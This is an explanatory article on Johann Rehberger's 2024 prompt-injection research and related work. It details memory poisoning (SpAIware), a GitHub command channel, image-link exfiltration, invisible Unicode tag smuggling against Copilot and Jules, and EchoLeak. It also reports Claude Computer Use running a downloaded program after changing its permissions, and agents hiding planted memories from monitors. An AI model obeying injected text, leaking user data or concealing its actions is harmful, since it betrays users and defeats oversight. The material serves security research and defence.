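# Johann Rehberger's Black Hat Europe 2024 talk on SpAIware and prompt injection exploits

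## The talk and its classification of attacks

The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave the talk "SpAIware & More: Advanced Prompt Injection Exploits in LLM Applications" in December 2024 at Black Hat Europe, a computer security conference in London. Black Hat (2024) scheduled the conference's briefings for 11 and 12 December at the ExCeL centre. The talk covered prompt injection in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In this attack, a model treats text it is processing as instructions, overriding what the user or developer wanted. The talk's key point, Rehberger later wrote in *AI Domination* on his blog, Embrace The Red, was that prompt injection can affect every part of the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three goals by which security professionals commonly judge a system.

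Rehberger works in red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems on its behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. According to The BlueHat Podcast's *Johann Rehberger on Researching AI & LLM Attacks* (2024), he had led red teams at Microsoft and Uber, and at the time of the talk he directed the red team at the games company Electronic Arts.

The talk's abstract, a companion paper, and Rehberger's own posts and interviews document what the talk contained. Black Hat's *SpAIware & More* (2025), the page for a webinar of the same title that he gave on 29 May 2025, very probably repeats the original abstract, since phrases on it also appear in a press preview from the day before the briefings opened, Leyden's *Black Hat Europe preview* (2024). The companion paper, Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024), went online on 8 December. It also draws on two years of blog posts and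 on a second talk, which MSRC's *Announcing the BlueHat 2024 Sessions* (2024) lists for 30 October at Microsoft's own security conference, so he did not necessarily present every exploit in the paper in London.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

An LLM retains nothing between requests. For each answer, the application assembles a context window: the developer's system instructions, any stored memories, the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages it has retrieved. All of this reaches the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes, so a sentence from a stranger's web page arrives in the same form as one from the developer. The training organisation SANS writes in a session description for its *SEC536* that the model does not distinguish levels of trust in that stream.

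Rehberger writes that prompt injection is, at its core, the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in a single prompt. This definition describes a condition more than an attack, and it places the fault in the application that assembles the prompt.

The company Preamble first found the weakness and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The developer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Rehberger accepts the comparison only in part, because developers have precise rules that prevent SQL injection, while prompt injection has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time. In a podcast interview, Strike Graph's *Hijacking AI Memory* (2025), he doubted that anyone would ever solve the problem against an adversary.

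A user who types an injection into a chatbot is mostly attacking the developer. Indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), is more dangerous to users. The attacker puts hostile text in third-party content, such as a web page, email or document, and the victim is the person who asks for a summary of it. Greshake's slides for Black Hat USA 2023 showed how a web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot persuade a user to give a name, then offer a link with that name in its address. Following the link sent the name to the attacker.

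How much harm injected text can do depends on what the application lets the model do. It can make a model that only writes mislead its reader, but with tool invocation, where the model calls outside functions such as browsing or searching email, it can also make the model act with the user's permissions. Rehberger demonstrated this in 2023 on ChatGPT's plugins, which were add-ons from outside developers. When a user opened his web page with ChatGPT, the text on it made the model call a plugin named Chat with Code and make the user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI removed that plugin, and later the whole plugin system. A similar attack stole a user's email through a plugin for the automation service Zapier. The fix was to require the user's confirmation before the plugin sent an email. Rehberger thinks Actions, which replaced plugins, have the same problem, though their developers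 can set a flag that forces a confirmation.

### How a displayed image leaks data

Data exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of a user's data to an attacker, can be done with an ordinary image and doesn't require a plugin. Chat interfaces commonly turn Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, into headings, links and images. The Markdown for an image contains a web address, and the user's browser fetches the image by sending a request to the server at that address. The address can include extra text after the server's name, and the server receives that text too.

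The attacker injects text that instructs the model to include an image in its answer, using an address on the attacker's server, and to append private information from the context window to that address, such as a short summary of the conversation. When the interface displays the answer, it automatically requests the image, and the attacker can read the private information in the server's log. The user does not have to click anything and may notice nothing, since the image can be a single pixel or empty.

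Greshake's 2023 slides show the same trick, but Rehberger looked for it in an unusual number of products. His paper lists eleven in which he discovered and reported the flaw, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat, and ranks it among the most common security vulnerabilities in LLM applications. According to *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2024), the slides of an earlier talk, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Discord had fixed the cases he listed there by November 2023, while ChatGPT's was marked "won't fix". That December, OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check on whether ChatGPT may display or open a web address. Rehberger added that some data could still leak through the web version and that the iOS app lacked the check.

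Fixes of this kind block one way of sending data out but don't prevent the injection itself. A common one is a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. Google's Bard had such a policy, but Rehberger, who had worked on the problem with Joseph Thacker and Greshake, bypassed it by running a script on Google's own script-hosting domains. Google also fixed that, but any policy has the same weakness if it trusts a domain where strangers can run code or read logs.

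### Five threats and three kinds of loss

The abstract names Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Google NotebookLM, Apple Intelligence, GitHub Copilot Chat and Anthropic's Claude among the targets, and arranges the material under five threats:

- misinformation, phishing and scams, including conditional instructions, which take effect only under chosen circumstances
- automatic tool invocation
- data exfiltration
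- "SpAIware and persistence", which means lasting control of an assistant through its long-term memory
- ASCII smuggling, or hiding text in Unicode characters that a model can read or write but that most interfaces do not display

Rehberger said he would discuss mitigations for each attack and what vendors were doing. In the paper, he classified mostly the same exploits by what the victim loses.

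| Property lost | Scenarios | Examples | Mitigations that Rehberger proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 8 | An image address carries chat text to an outside server; a plugin makes private repositories public | Do not load images or links from untrusted domains; show the user what a tool call will do before it runs |
| Integrity | 5 | Text in a Google Doc turns the AI's output into a scam message; Gemini displays a link that joins the victim to a scammer's video call | Treat model output as untrusted; encode it for the place where it will appear; cite sources |
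| Availability | 3 | A tool's result triggers the same tool again, without end; an email makes the assistant refuse to summarise it | Limit query length, running time and request rates; guard against recursive tool calls; keep a person in the loop |

Some of the scenarios outside the table are simple. In the first on the confidentiality list, users talk a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, where developers sometimes leave secrets. Another involves Slack, Discord and Teams, which fetch a preview of any link that appears in a chat, so a link can leak data before anyone clicks it. The integrity list includes the Google Docs scam, which Rehberger reported to Google on 22 June 2023. It was still unresolved when he wrote the paper eighteen months later.

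The paper cites the London talk itself for only two demonstrations. One is the remote control of ChatGPT through instructions in its memory. The other is an email whose hidden text made Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, report that it was currently unavailable instead of giving a summary. Rehberger told Strike Graph that Google's Gemini, going through the same inbox months later, unexpectedly told him that Apple Intelligence was unavailable.

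Rehberger probably added the fifth integrity scenario, terminal escape codes, only in later versions of the talk. These are control characters that a model can write into its output and that a command-line window interprets as commands instead of displaying. None of the abstract's five headings covers them. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a December 2025 talk, lists them as a sixth entry alongside the original five.

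### How well the triad sorts the attacks

The two lists do not correspond because the triad classifies harms, while the five threats are mostly techniques (scams are the exception). In the 2025 slides, Rehberger relabelled the threats as TTPs, a security abbreviation for tactics, techniques and procedures. A single technique can cause several kinds of harm, so it can belong in several categories of the triad or fit poorly in one.

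The paper lists ASCII smuggling under integrity, but the technique's most serious use was to carry stolen data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an exploit the paper lists under confidentiality. Memory attacks appear under confidentiality when they leak conversations and under availability when they make ChatGPT refuse to answer. They are not listed under integrity, although storing false information about a user is a loss of integrity. One of the first things Rehberger planted in ChatGPT's memory was the false claim that he was 102 years old.

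The eighth confidentiality scenario fits its heading even less well. It involves Claude Computer Use, a version of Anthropic's model that operates a desktop computer. Rehberger made a web page that asked the reader to download and launch a program. Claude downloaded the file and tried to launch it, and when it would not run, Claude changed its permissions so that it would. The program then connected the machine to a server under Rehberger's control. An attacker with that connection can read the victim's files, alter them or switch the machine off, so the attack compromises integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Anthropic had warned in its documentation that the system could not protect itself against prompt injection, which left isolating the machine as the main safeguard. The company closed Rehberger's report, saying that its warning already covered the risk.

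The triad also drops the distinction between attackers that Rehberger drew in his April 2024 slides. He separated faults in the model, jailbreaks in which the user is the attacker, and indirect injections by a third party, and he placed printing the system prompt among the user's attacks. The paper puts it at the head of a list that also includes the theft of users' conversations, though the user is the attacker when a system prompt is printed, and the developer bears the loss. This matters for defence because a developer protects a system prompt by keeping secrets out of it, and filtering web pages or emails would not help.

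Integrity is the loosest of the three headings. In the Strike Graph interview, Rehberger said that an LLM application loses integrity "sort of by definition" because the model rephrases whatever it retrieves, and in the paper he also counts bias and unfairness as integrity problems. This seems too broad. He quotes a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, which defines integrity as guarding against *improper* modification, and a paraphrase that the user asked for is not improper. If every summary is a loss of integrity, the heading cannot separate an attack from normal use. His examples fit the narrower definition, because in both the Google Docs scam and the video-call link an outsider decided what the victim would see.

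The evidence is weakest for availability attacks, which have no separate heading in the abstract. Of the paper's three scenarios, the endless loop did not work on ChatGPT, which stopped after ten invocations. The other two are refusals, and someone whose assistant will not summarise an email can usually read it themselves. Rehberger's argument is stronger for automated systems in which a model is the bottleneck. If a model screens files for malware, text inside a file might stop it from giving any verdict. His closest real example, which he had only read about, was a comment in a file that caused a scanner to judge the file harmless. He classed that as a bypass of a security control, and it looks more like a false verdict than a missing one, which would put it under integrity.

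The talk's central claim still holds, because it is about what is possible, and one working exploit for each property is enough to establish it. Rehberger has several for confidentiality and integrity and at least two for availability. The counts of eight, five and three reflect what one researcher chose to try and publish, so they don't show how common each kind of attack is.

The scheme is most useful for explaining these attacks to people who already work in security. Rehberger said in the interview that discussion of prompt injection had focused too much on probabilities, and that OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, had at first closed his reports because its policy did not cover them. A vendor can file odd model behaviour under "model safety" and take no further action, but it is harder to do that with a report of lost confidentiality, such as a web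 page being able to read a customer's conversations. The terms were also familiar to the field, because NIST had already used a nearly identical trio (privacy, integrity and availability) in its taxonomy of attacks on AI.

The list of techniques is a better guide to choosing a defence than the three properties, because a defence blocks a technique whatever harm the attacker uses it to cause. Rehberger, for example, recommends output encoding, which makes a program display special characters instead of interpreting them as commands, under all three properties.

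## Planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory

Most of the attacks described so far end with the conversation, because the injected text is no longer in the context window when the user starts a new chat. Instructions planted in ChatGPT's long-term memory can persist across chats. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024 and extended it to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users by that September. During those months, Rehberger found that a stranger's document could make ChatGPT write to its memory, and then that a planted entry could make it leak every later conversation. For the London talk, he added a way to send ChatGPT new instructions after the first infection.

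### False memories

ChatGPT saved memories through a tool that its system prompt called "bio". When a user asked it to remember something, the model called the tool, which stored a short entry, and the interface displayed "Memory updated". The application then copied the stored entries to the end of the system prompt in each new conversation, so the model received them alongside OpenAI's own instructions. Rehberger worked this out in May 2024 by getting ChatGPT to print the system prompt, and described it in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*.

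The tool responded to ordinary requests, so Rehberger tested whether a request could come from someone other than the user. He tried placing requests in connected documents, images and web pages.

ChatGPT had just gained the ability to open files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. When a user referred to a Google Doc containing Rehberger's instructions, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used these memories in the next conversation. He had first got the attack working with an uploaded image. He gives no success rate for either method but mentions no difficulty with them. He could create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

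Planting memories through browsing was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's web page but did not call the memory tool. He first suspected a hard control, such as a block on all tool calls once web content had entered the chat, but more testing ruled that out. The resistance seemed to come from a language model's judgement, and different wording could defeat it. A page that asked for an image and then a memory worked two or three times. Delaying the request to a later turn of the conversation was "flaky". In a follow-up post on Embrace The Red, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he reported that newly worded pages added or deleted memories close to 100% of the time. These were one person's informal trials, but they show that a defence of this kind guarantees little, since only the phrasing of the attack had changed.

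OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He replied that the attack clearly damaged the integrity of a user's stored memories and of all future conversations. He seems right, since an outsider was changing data in someone else's account. The user could notice the "Memory updated" message and delete the entry, but that only repairs the damage afterwards.

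### SpAIware

A false memory can mislead the user, but stealing data also requires a way to send it out. The easiest way was through a displayed image, which a check called url_safe was supposed to block. Before fetching an image, the ChatGPT client sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, and it fetched the image only if the server classified the address as safe.

Rehberger described two gaps in the check the day he noticed it, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. First, its decisions were hard to explain. He tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, enough to leak a little text slowly. Second, the client had to request the check, so OpenAI had to add it to each app separately, which is why the iOS app lacked it. He suggested checking on the server instead, which would cover all clients. He guessed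 that OpenAI had avoided this so that answers could appear on screen as the model produced them.

In 2024 OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for macOS that, like the Android app, lacked the url_safe check. Rehberger combined this gap with memory poisoning and named the result SpAIware. He demonstrated it on the macOS app in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user opens a hostile web page or document with ChatGPT, text in it makes the model save a memory. The memory is an instruction to include an invisible image in every answer, with the conversation attached to the image's address. Each new chat then starts with that instruction in the context window, and the app fetches the image without checking its address. After the user visits the page once, the attacker receives everything the user types and everything ChatGPT answers.

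The disclosure took seventeen months from the first report to the fix:

- **April 2023:** Rehberger reports image-based exfiltration to OpenAI.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI introduces url_safe, but only in the web app.
- **May 2024:** He reports that third-party content can write memories, and OpenAI closes the report.
- **June 2024:** He reports the complete attack, with a video.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI fixes the leak in ChatGPT version 1.2024.247. Rehberger presents the attack on 20 September at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference.

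The fix blocked the exfiltration path, but a website or document could still plant arbitrary memories, as Rehberger pointed out when he published. OpenAI had closed an earlier report that showed only false memories, then acted within about three months on one that showed stolen conversations. It apparently regarded the loss of confidentiality, but not the loss of integrity, as a security problem.

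Even where url_safe was running, data could still leak in other ways. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, attacked the tool ChatGPT uses to open web pages. ChatGPT would open an address only if the prompt already contained it, so the model could not simply add the user's data to an address. Schwartzman's injected text therefore supplied several complete addresses, one for each age range, and ChatGPT revealed the user's age range by opening the matching one. A more elaborate version leaked a postal code digit by digit, up to ten characters per prompt. Both demonstrations required the user to paste a long text containing the injection. Schwartzman also explained how memory could make the attack worse. One injection could tell ChatGPT to record a personal detail whenever it came up, and a second, perhaps a month later, could collect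 it. OpenAI judged the report "non applicable".

### Remote control

SpAIware's instructions stayed the same once they were in memory. For the talk's new demonstration, Rehberger built a command and control (C2) system, a channel that sends new orders to compromised machines, so that he could change the instructions. He called the ChatGPT instance under its control a "ZombAI".

The infection came from a GitHub issue, a public discussion page attached to a software project. When the user opened it with ChatGPT, the issue's text planted a memory that made ChatGPT visit another GitHub issue and follow the instructions there. Rehberger had planned one visit a day, but for the demonstration he made ChatGPT check whenever a new conversation began or the user typed a greeting.

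ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already visited, so revisiting the same address would have returned the first instruction again. The planted memory therefore contained a counter. Before each visit, ChatGPT increased the counter by one, stored the new value, and used it to pick the next page in a numbered series. Rehberger wrote each new instruction on the next page in the series.

During an injection, url_safe also restricted which sites ChatGPT would open. It treated GitHub as safe, although anyone can post there. One injected instruction changed the user's name in memory. Another made ChatGPT generate a picture of the user that reflected several false memories planted by earlier instructions, including the name Neo.

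Rehberger could use GitHub to deliver instructions but not to collect stolen data, because only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can read the server's logs. He needed a second trusted domain that accepts data in an ordinary web request and lets a customer see the requests it received. Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service, did both, and he found other candidates. OpenAI was trusting whole domains, including some where outsiders can rent space.

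Rehberger showed lasting control of a demonstration instance. He could change its behaviour repeatedly and extract data without infecting it again. That this could extend to a botnet, a large group of compromised systems under common command, was an inference. On Embrace The Red he claimed only its "foundational elements", and he described no network of infected accounts. His design would also have had trouble at scale. ChatGPT checked for orders only when its user was chatting, so an attacker could not choose when an order took effect. Users who chatted more often would move through the numbered pages faster, leaving different instances on different orders. GitHub could also have deleted the pages. An attacker might solve all of these problems, but Rehberger did not need to solve them for his demonstration.

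*Compromising LLMs*, presented by Greshake, Endres and colleagues at Black Hat USA 2023, had already listed both parts of the idea under future attacks. One was a model fetching instructions from a C2 server, with the question "LLM Botnets?", and the other was persistence through infected memory. Rehberger made the two work together in a widely used product.

Rehberger disclosed the findings to OpenAI in early October 2024 with three recommendations: ask the user before storing a memory, revisit url_safe, and disable automatic tool invocation once untrusted data is in the chat. His earlier posts also suggest limiting how many memories a model can save at once, requiring confirmation before it deletes them all, and using taint tracking, which labels untrusted data so that the application can detect which conversations contain it. Disabling automatic tool calls is the strongest of these measures,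 since it would stop both the memory write and the later visits to fetch the attacker's instructions, however the attacker phrased the text. But an assistant that cannot use its tools after reading a web page is much less useful, which probably explains why vendors have preferred narrower restrictions.

### What OpenAI has changed

Trusted domains and memory writing both remained problems after the talk. On 10 December 2024, the day before the London briefings opened, the security company Tenable independently reported that url_safe always approved links on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed sites, so an attacker only needed a site in Bing's index. The bypass was still unresolved when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), whose timeline runs to March 2025. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Tenable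 had also found that a website could poison ChatGPT's memory when a user asked for a summary of it.

By late 2025 OpenAI had added restrictions, which the security company Radware described and bypassed in *ZombieAgent*. ChatGPT could no longer alter a web address before opening it, use memory in a chat where it had used connectors (links to services such as Gmail), or open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

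Radware's researcher Zvika Babo got around the first rule much as Schwartzman had, by supplying a prepared address for each character. ChatGPT could not use a connector and then memory, but it could read memory and then use a connector. Babo planted two memory entries through a shared file. One made ChatGPT open a particular email from the attacker in the victim's inbox each time the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The email served the same purpose as Rehberger's GitHub pages. The other entry made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Babo also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

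Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), the fix lets ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sets out the general rule. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If an address has not been recorded, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI explained that lists of trusted sites are not enough because those sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, which is how Tenable's bypass worked.

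The new rule should also block Rehberger's Azure channel, since no crawler would have recorded an address containing fresh chat text. It offers less protection against the channel he used to send instructions, because a public page of instructions may well be in the index and opening it leaks nothing through the address. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

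Some leakage may also remain. Nearly three years after his first report, Rehberger welcomed OpenAI's openness in the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. According to a summary of the post on daily.dev, he thought an attacker could still assign letters to addresses already in the index, and suggested preventing repeated visits to the same address within a session. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a server log from 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's explanation, showing an invented birth date arriving through ChatGPT's web tool. This single proof of concept shows that a path existed, but not how reliable it was.

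OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for users who want stronger protection. Lockdown Mode reached organisations in February and personal accounts from June. It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, limits images in answers and turns off several other features that contact outside servers. These are fixed software controls, so persuading the model does not remove them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that Simon Willison approved of the setting but inferred that ChatGPT without it cannot fully block a determined attempt to steal data.

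OpenAI states in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that the mode "does not change memory". It is a good defence against SpAIware but does little about the false memories of May 2024.

In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that builds a summary of the user in the background from past chats. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can correct the summary, see some of the sources behind a personalised answer, or open a temporary chat, which never creates memories, but OpenAI acknowledges that neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. The change also makes Rehberger's first recommendation harder to apply, because there is no obvious moment to ask the user about an entry when memory is updated in the background.

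ChatGPT often asks for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI's help page on memory describes how to review and correct what ChatGPT has stored, but it describes no step for approving memories before ChatGPT saves them. Of Rehberger's three recommendations, OpenAI has done the most on link checking. It has also restricted some combinations of tools, but it seems not to have adopted confirmation for memories.

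### Gemini and personal agents

Google had a stricter rule for Gemini, which generally did not call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger found a way around this rule using a technique he had first noticed in Google Bard in November 2023. He reported the bypass to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a hostile document that makes Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save false facts if the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". Gemini then asks a question that invites that reply. When the user answers, Gemini treats the save as the user's own request.

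Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The user does have to keep chatting, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be rare, but argued that they could still affect an individual significantly. The bypass also shows that the restriction he advises on tool calls has to last as long as the untrusted text remains in the context window, not just for the turn in which the model reads it.

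These demonstrations show that memory attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the success rate for personal agents, which keep a memory and handle tasks such as checking email, sometimes while the user is away. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. An attack counts as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, does not reveal the attack in its visible reply, and behaves differently in a later session because of the memory.

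The researchers trained a model, MemGhost, to write the emails, using a simulated agent as the target. Another model scored how well each email planted its memory and how little the agent's reply disclosed. The researchers tested MemGhost on 56 cases held out of training. The table gives the share of complete successes.

| Agent and model | Five hand-written attacks | MemGhost, agent working in the background | MemGhost, user present | MemGhost, user asks what the agent did |
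|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Simple attacks of the kind that worked on ChatGPT in 2024 failed completely against these two models, and MemGhost succeeded because its attacker was trained. On a cheaper model, Grok 4.1 Fast, a plain request to save the memory silently still succeeded in 78.6% of background cases. Existing defences did not help much. A filter that inspected incoming emails missed about 92% of MemGhost's, and a monitor that reviewed the agent's whole record missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude agent. The reported success rates are probably somewhat high, because the researchers kept only 108 of 200 candidate memories, discarding those that did not change behaviour even when inserted directly.

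The last column supports Rehberger's insistence that users should be able to see memory changes. When Zhang and colleagues had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done, OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed the attack. The user could then delete the entry. MemGhost did best when the agent checked email in the background, where no user is present to ask for a report.

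## Invisible text and the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit

Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot reached more valuable data than his memory attacks on ChatGPT, but unlike them, it did not last beyond one conversation. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search the email and documents that its user can open. Rehberger extracted that data using ASCII smuggling, which hid it inside an ordinary-looking link.

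### Text that only the model reads

Computers store text as numbers. ASCII, an old standard, assigns numbers to the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Unicode, which covers most of the world's scripts, keeps those numbers and also has a block of characters called Tags that mirrors ASCII. The code for a character's invisible counterpart in this block is its ASCII code plus E0000 in hexadecimal (base 16).

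In the word "hi", the letter h is U+0068 and i is U+0069 ("U+" marks a Unicode number), so the hidden version is U+E0068 followed by U+E0069. Most programs display nothing for these characters, but anyone who copies the surrounding text copies them too, and a language model receives them with the rest of the text. In Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, Rehberger attributes this to such characters appearing in the training data and to tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, being able to handle them.

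A filter can detect the hidden text by checking each character's number. Characters from U+E0000 to U+E007F belong to the Tags block, and subtracting E0000 recovers the hidden letter. The main complication is that a few emoji use tag characters legitimately, such as the flag of England, which contains six. A scanner that Rehberger wrote in 2026 gives a serious warning only for more than ten tag characters in a row, or more than 100 scattered through a file, so a hidden "hi" would not trigger one. A filter that deletes every tag character would remove even short messages, but it would also break a few flag emoji.

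Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* dates the discovery to 11 January 2024, when the researcher Riley Goodside showed that hidden text could give a model instructions. Goodside's example looked like ordinary pasted text, but its invisible part made ChatGPT call the image generator DALL-E. Kai Greshake pointed out that a model could also write hidden text in its answers. Rehberger built ASCII Smuggler, a web tool for encoding and decoding such text in tests, and then used hidden output in the Copilot exploit.

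Hidden text also weakens human approval, a common safeguard against prompt injection. A person who checks an email before forwarding it, or a task before assigning it to an AI agent, can review only the visible text. In August 2025, Rehberger demonstrated this on Jules, Google's coding agent, in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. He wrote a GitHub issue in which he visibly requested a harmless code comment and used hidden text to request an extra function. When he assigned the issue to Jules, the agent also received the hidden text, added the function and ran the code.

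Jules's written plan mentioned the extra function, so a careful reader could have caught it, but the plan was approved automatically. It is safer to have a person approve the action a model proposes than the text it was given, but the display must show the whole action. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026), Anthropic fixed a flaw in its coding agent in August 2026 that let tabs or invisible characters hide part of a command from the user's approval dialog.

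### The attack on Copilot

Rehberger describes the full exploit chain in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. The victim received an email or shared document containing Rehberger's instructions and used Copilot to read it. Copilot followed the instructions and searched for another message without asking the victim. It wrote that message's contents in invisible tag characters at the end of a link to Rehberger's server, then displayed the link and encouraged the victim to click it. Clicking the link sent the whole address to the server, including the invisible text, which Rehberger decoded with ASCII Smuggler. His instructions included one worked example of the encoding to make Copilot better at producing it.

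| Step | What it needed | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot obeys text in an email or document | A stranger's text in the same context window as the user's request | Nothing dependable; filters stop some injections |
| Copilot searches for other messages | Tool invocation without the user's approval | Asking the user first, or disabling search once untrusted text is present |
| Copilot hides what it finds in a link | A model that can write tag characters and an interface that does not show them | Removing tag characters from answers |
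| The user clicks the link | A clickable link to an outside site, and a user who trusts it | Not displaying such links |

Rehberger recommended versions of the last three defences to Microsoft. Removing tag characters is the easiest and probably the weakest, because ASCII smuggling only made the user more likely to click. A link can carry the same data in visible characters, perhaps scrambled to look like the tracking codes that many links contain. Stopping the search would have limited the theft to what was already in the conversation. Blocking outside links would have stopped data from leaving through them, however the attacker encoded it.

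Rehberger demonstrated stealing sales figures and the confirmation codes that the messaging service Slack emails to people logging in. The codes are a more alarming example because they could help an attacker get into another account, but they are harder to exploit because they usually expire quickly. Both thefts required the user to click a link. Automatic image loading would have made the click unnecessary, but Microsoft had already fixed that flaw in Copilot's predecessor, Bing Chat. Rehberger calls the exploit reliable but gives no success rate, and his demonstrations could not show how many real users would click the link.

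An attacker could also add conditional instructions that take effect only when a chosen person reads the message through Copilot, because the context window can include the user's name. For example, an attacker could email a whole department with instructions that take effect only for the finance director, while a colleague who asked Copilot about the same email would get a normal summary. That would make the attack harder to notice and investigate. Rehberger lists the condition as optional, and adding it gives the attack another way to fail, because the model must also judge the condition correctly.

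### From low severity to a working exploit

Rehberger reported on 17 January 2024 that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. Microsoft's Security Response Center (MSRC) closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the flaw would not be minor as part of a longer exploit, and received no answer. On 10 February he opened a new report with a complete exploit chain that stole sales data, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case. In March he added the theft of Slack codes.

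Rehberger had planned to present the exploit at a conference in April, but held it back when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. In mid-May the company was still working on what it called a comprehensive fix. By 2 July the exploit had stopped working, and he published it on 24 August during a talk at HITCON, a security conference in Taiwan.

The first rating is defensible if invisible characters are considered alone, because hidden text in an answer doesn't send data to anyone. But Copilot already followed instructions in documents, searched without asking the user and displayed clickable links, so the technique Rehberger reported was the last part needed for an attack. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it closed his report on false memories.

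Since nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, a vendor could rate such reports better by assuming that an attacker already controls the model's output and asking what the new flaw adds. On that assumption, a way to hide data in a link is a serious finding. A vendor that rated every report by its worst case could not set priorities, because almost any oddity is dangerous in some imaginable combination. But this combination needed only features that Copilot already had, and Rehberger built it in 24 days.

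Microsoft did not explain its fix. Rehberger noticed that Copilot had apparently stopped displaying links some months before he published. He asked MSRC to share the details so that other developers could learn from them, but got no response. Prompt injection still worked, so any new way of sending data out would make Copilot vulnerable again.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Within months, the security company Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot leak data without the victim clicking anything or even opening the email, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company's research team, Aim Labs, reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Aim Labs published the flaw in June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

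The victim had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email that repeated its instructions under many headings about office matters, such as leave and training new staff. A question on any of these topics could bring up a matching passage.

The email then had to get past four defences:

- Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts missed it because the text seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI.
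- Copilot removed links to outside sites, which fits what Rehberger had noticed, but it did not recognise a less common Markdown notation for links and images.
- Copilot's Content Security Policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages on request.
- Copilot normally cites its sources, so the email told its reader never to refer to it.

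In EchoLeak, the browser fetched an image automatically. The attack did not use ASCII smuggling because it had no link that needed to look harmless. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. That seems fair, although getting past so many defences at once was a considerable achievement. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Ravia argues for a rule limiting what data a text can make the model use, because a classifier would have to recognise too many possible phrasings. Under such a rule, an email from outside the organisation could not make the model use internal data. This would also have stopped Rehberger's chain at its second step. But people often want Copilot to combine external emails with internal data, for example when they ask it to answer a customer's email using internal documents.

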